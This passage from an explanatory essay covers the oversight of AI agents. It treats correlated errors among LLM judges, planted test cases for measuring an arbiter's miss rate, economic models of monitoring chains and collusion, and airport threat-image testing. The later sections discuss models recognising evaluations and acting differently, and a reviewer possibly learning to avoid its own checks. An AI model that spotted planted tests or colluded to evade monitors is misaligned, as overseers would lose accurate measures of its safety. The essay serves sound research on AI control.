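If each checker misses 10% of harmful actions (*p* = 10%), the two together miss 1% when ρ = 0, but 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, when ρ = 0.5. With that correlation, adding the second checker reduces misses by 45% instead of 90%. It also blocks some harmless actions that the first would have allowed. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions and those errors also have a correlation of 0.5, together they block 7.4%.

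Larger panels run into a limit. The average error of *n* checkers fluctuates as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten checkers are worth 1.8 independent checkers, and no number of them is worth more than two.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of shared mistakes that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, is

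(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. On questions with two options, unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, the same as the correlation in the example of the two checkers. On questions with more options, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities a model gives to each option.

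Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't fully remove this bias, because models from different developers can also make similar mistakes, and across 130 models this similarity was greater among the more capable ones.

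*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The paper also shows that a judge relying on its own answers underrates models better than itself and overrates worse ones, which is a problem for any chain in which a weaker model judges a stronger one. Such a judge marks the stronger model wrong on questions that the stronger model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

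Recent models still seem to have this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two of them were wrong together on about 5% of cases, 7.7 times the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent. The table compares panels on 400 general pairs of answers and 300 pairs about safety.

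| Panel | Error correlation, general | Worth in independent judges, general | Majority right, general | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six strong models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Six strong and five small | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the small models made the panel's errors much more varied. On the general pairs, the mixed panel was still less accurate than the three strongest models, because the added variety didn't make up for the many extra mistakes. On the safety pairs, where the strong models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best, getting about seven more of the 300 pairs right than the five small models.

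Part of the overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation in a panel of weaker judges, but strong judges make so few errors that bad labels could account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, far below the roughly 94% that such independent judges would reach. Even unanimous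 votes were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy helped little.

Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three of his main datasets. He picked that judge in hindsight, though, and it was a Qwen model on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap: a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

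Models' errors overlap on forecasting questions as well as exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

None of these experiments tested arbiters that approve an agent's actions, where the correlation could be higher or lower. But a developer who assumes that two checkers fail independently will probably overrate the second one. The developer can measure the correlation by running both checkers on cases with known answers and counting how often they fail on the same case.

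### When checking is easier than doing

The case for chains is strongest where a weak model can recognise a good answer that it couldn't have produced. For example, solving a hard sudoku takes a long search, while checking a finished one only means looking for repeated digits.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker improves accuracy across 37 models and nine kinds of task. In their setup, one model, the solver, proposes answers until another, the checker, accepts one. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and eight wrong, so 87% of accepted answers are right and the gain is 27 points. If the solver were right only 10% of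 the time, the same checker would accept nine right answers and 18 wrong ones, so only a third of accepted answers would be right.

The gain was largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked its own work. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but more inclined to accept wrong answers from their own. Checking helped most with maths and logic. It may give no advantage on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know a date can't easily check one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found no gain from checking on one set of factual questions, and other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

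Checking a problem's answer can also take fewer tokens than solving the problem. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o performed equally well on a set of maths problems whether it solved them itself or checked a much smaller model's answers, but checking took 193 tokens per problem instead of 483. A developer could use the saved tokens for a longer check.

A weaker supervisor can contribute knowledge that the stronger model lacks. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones already trained for the task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their supervisors', and such differences are also what make a second checker worthwhile.

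Better information can matter more than a better checker, as it did for the approver that saw what a command had done. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether nine models could spot a simple data type mismatch. They averaged 60.9% on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly, and the more capable models did not do noticeably better. When told what to compare, the same models scored 99.7% and 100%. The paper attributes most of the shortfall to something other than capability, but leaves 16.2 points of it unexplained. To give such an instruction, a developer must already know what the checker should look for.

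OpenAI's code reviewer combines several of these advantages. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reviewer with access to the whole project and permission to run code caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. Running the code adds evidence that another opinion can't, because a failed test doesn't depend on what any model believes. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code.

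But the reviewer and the author of the code are the same underlying model, the arrangement that gained least in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's thinking time, its performance fell faster on code the model had written than on code by people. Its comments led to a change 46% of the time on the model's code and 53% on people's. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code, but acknowledge that they have no clean measure of whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. The rates cover only problems that the reviewer raised, and the test of thinking time used only bugs that people had already identified, so neither would include a flaw that the author, the reviewer and the people all missed.

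## Planted tests: how to check a monitor whose work cannot be seen

A monitor that looks carefully and finds no problems gives the same report as one that doesn't look at all. Economists have studied this problem in people whose job is to monitor others, and one of their answers is to plant cases where the employer already knows what the monitor should find.

### Guards who watch one another

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) discussed the Roman poet Juvenal's problem that guards themselves need guards. Hurwicz thought this regress could end. In one of his examples, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are enough if being watched keeps people honest. People outside the chain may also gain from exposing dishonest guards. Voters, for example, can remove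 an official who tolerates corruption. Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials, who were unelected but advanced their careers through the case, caught the members in a sting.

The circle works only if the guards don't collude. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) points out that each guard in a circle has indirect power over the guard who watches them, which makes collusion likely. He proves that a straight chain also fails if monitors care only about money, investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, and neighbours in the chain can bribe each other.

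1. A monitor who catches someone can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe. The reward must therefore be at least as large as the fine that the guilty person would pay to avoid.
2. A large reward tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating, so a false accusation must also carry a large fine.
3. The next monitor, who checks the accusation, then needs a reward at least as large as that fine, and so on up the chain.

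Suppose an investigation costs 1 and uncovers wrongdoing half the time, and no reward can exceed 10. Under Strulovici's formula, each reward must be at least 5.3% larger than the one before, so the rewards pass 10 within about 45 levels. A monitor at that level won't investigate honestly, so the monitor below has no reason to either, and so on back to the first. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically.

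### Paying a monitor to find what the employer hid

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that gives a monitor a reason to check even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see the result. An earlier version, Rahman (2010), introduces the idea with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the count, but if she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

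Ann's solution is to take money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage.

In the formal version, the worker is called Friday and the monitor Robinson. Working costs Friday 1, and looking costs Robinson 1. If Robinson looks, he learns whether Friday worked. The employer secretly asks Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise, then pays Robinson as follows.

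| Employer's secret request to Friday | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/μ | 0 |
| Shirk | 0 | 1/(1 − μ) |

With μ = 0.9, the employer pays Robinson 1.11 for a correct report of "worked" and 10 for a correct report of "shirked". If Robinson looks, he is always right and earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of looking. If he never looks, he also averages 1, whether he always reports "worked" (0.9 × 1.11) or always reports "shirked" (0.1 × 10). He gains nothing by looking, so the employer must pay a little more. If every payment is 50% higher, he averages 2 after costs by looking and 1.5 by not looking.

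Robinson doesn't have to look every day. If the employer asks him to look on a random 5% of days and pays Friday 20 for a good report on those days, Friday expects to earn 1 a day by working, which covers his effort. The employer loses some of Friday's work to the tests. Rahman notes that secretly asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as change the colour of his socks, would avoid this loss. Rare tests also require large payments. An employer who asks Friday to shirk only once in 1,000 days must pay Robinson 1,000 for catching him.

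Rahman proves when contracts of this kind can work. Suppose the employer wants to get as close as possible to some arrangement, such as Friday working and Robinson hardly ever looking. Large enough payments can achieve this, whatever the two of them prefer, if and only if every way of disobeying would change the pattern of reports in some situation the employer can occasionally create.

Lapses in monitoring don't have to meet this condition, which is how Rahman ends the regress. Suppose Robinson finds a lazier way to monitor. If it changes his reports in some situation, the employer can create that situation and make the lazier method unprofitable. If it never changes his reports, it catches Friday just as well and the employer loses nothing. Robinson may then find an even lazier method, but he has only finitely many to choose from, so the sequence ends.

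Collusion can defeat the contract. If Friday tells Robinson what the employer asked for, Robinson can give the right answer without looking, and Friday can stop working too. Rahman observes that keeping the secret is also a stable outcome, and gives a modified contract under which Friday gains nothing by sharing it. But with only one worker, no contract can stop Robinson from buying the secret.

### Bombs that exist only on the screen

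Many airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. The screener learns the answer at once. The method, called threat image projection, also gives screeners practice, which is useful because people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 3% of bags carried a planted image. The airport had also run covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items past the checkpoint, so the researchers could compare results from the two kinds of test.

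In 1,184 covert tests, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Scores on planted images were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but too high as estimates of how often they found real items.

Each screener had to see about 100 planted images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Decisions that affect someone's job need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Over time, as scores rose towards the maximum, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or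 just more familiar with the images.

Some planted images also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine bags from a set of 600 planted images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out bags with little in them lowered the detection rate much more, by about ten percentage points, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. Putting the images where an attacker would hide a weapon would therefore improve the test more than making them look perfect.

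The airport data include no usable false-alarm rate. Rahman's contract avoids this weakness by also paying the monitor for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong.

Someone must also make sure the testing happens. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some airports had not reported their screeners' test results for 2009 to 2014. The agency that runs airport security had itself judged the pass rates from one of its covert-testing programmes unreliable. Results from planted images were missing from the national database in every year GAO examined, and the security agency issued new procedures in October 2016.

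### What 300 planted cases can establish

A developer can test an arbiter by planting dangerous actions among those it reviews and counting how many it approves. If the arbiter's true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, its chance of catching all *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An arbiter that misses at least 1% of planted cases has at most a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 of them without a miss. If an arbiter does so, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in *n* planted cases, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%.

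Planting dangerous actions is much faster than waiting for real ones. If 20 in every 10,000 real actions are dangerous, the developer would need about 150,000 actions to collect 300 dangerous ones. Someone would also have to find them, including the ones the arbiter had let through.

The calculation treats the 300 cases as independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the developer writes ten dangerous commands and makes 30 versions of each by changing the file names. If the arbiter treats all the versions of a command alike, the test effectively has only ten cases, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below 26%.

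Reusing the cases also weakens the result. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an arbiter, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and keeps any version that catches all 300 cases. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes by luck. The developer should test the chosen version again on new cases.

The limit also applies only to cases like those planted. Suppose 80% of real dangerous actions resemble the planted ones, and the arbiter misses 1% of these. The other 20% are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the arbiter misses half of them. Its overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, and planting more cases of the familiar kind would not reveal this.

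### From wages to retraining

A developer can't motivate a trained arbiter with wages, but can use planted cases to retrain it or decide whether to replace it. Rahman's payments reward each correct answer in inverse proportion to how often the employer makes it the right one, so giving the same answer every time earns no more than guessing. Developers of language-model routers use a similar weighting in training to stop a router from always choosing the most common model.

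Copying the contract exactly would be a mistake, however. If Friday shirks on a day when the employer asked him to work, and Robinson truthfully reports it, Robinson earns nothing. This does no harm in the theory, because the contract gets Friday to do as he is asked. But a developer who plants flaws in some pieces of code and assumes the rest are clean would penalise an arbiter for finding a genuine flaw there. Someone should check such "false alarms" before the developer trains on them.

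Planted tests also affect people and models differently. A screener who knows that any bag might contain a test has a reason to examine every bag, but a classifier with fixed weights doesn't become more careful when its developer starts planting cases. For such an arbiter, tests during use only measure performance, and any improvement comes from what the developer does with the results. Cases that the developer has used to train the arbiter no longer give a fair estimate of its miss rate.

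On the other hand, testing software is much easier than testing people. A developer can run thousands of planted cases on a copy of the arbiter and reset it after each one, so fatigue and memory of earlier tests don't affect the results. Tests during real use are harder to arrange, because a planted command must do no damage even if the arbiter approves it. The software around the arbiter has to block the command whatever the arbiter decides, as Anthropic's did when the company tested how well people review permission requests.

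If a developer instructs the capable model, acting as a coding agent, to plant a flaw, and the arbiter reads the agent's explanations, a hint in them could reveal the test. Removing the explanations prevents this, but the code itself could still contain a hint. Using the same model as both agent and arbiter adds a risk even without any hint, because the two may share blind spots.

Planted cases test only what reaches the monitor. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published by the evaluation group METR in October, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including unmonitored training runs.

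### Whether models can recognise a test

If an arbiter can tell planted cases from real ones, the test can understate how often it misses real dangerous actions. Suppose it recognises 90% of planted cases and catches all of those, but misses 20% of all other dangerous actions, planted or real. The developer would measure a miss rate of 2%, while the rate in real use would be 20%. If the arbiter recognised and caught every planted case, it could get a perfect score on 300 of them whatever its real miss rate was.

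This can happen without any intent to deceive. If every planted command mentions an invented company, an arbiter trained on those commands may learn to react to the company's name instead of the danger. It would then do well on new tests written in the same style, much as screeners found it easier to spot a bomb lying at an odd angle.

A more capable model might also work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about grading mainly in alignment tests, which is consistent with this, although those tests may have given it more reason to do so.

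This evidence comes from tests of models' own conduct, not of arbiters judging another model's actions. It shows that recognising a test can distort the result, but not how often an arbiter would recognise a well-disguised planted command. To get some idea of how recognisable the planted cases are, a developer could train a separate classifier to tell them from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the planted cases contain clues that the arbiter might also use. If it fails, a more capable arbiter might still find clues that the classifier missed.

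Like the airports, developers could also run many easily produced planted cases and a smaller number of labour-intensive tests in which skilled testers attempt realistic attacks on a live system. A much lower score on the realistic attacks would indicate that the planted cases were too easy or too recognisable as tests. Similar scores would be reassuring, unless the arbiter could recognise both kinds of test.
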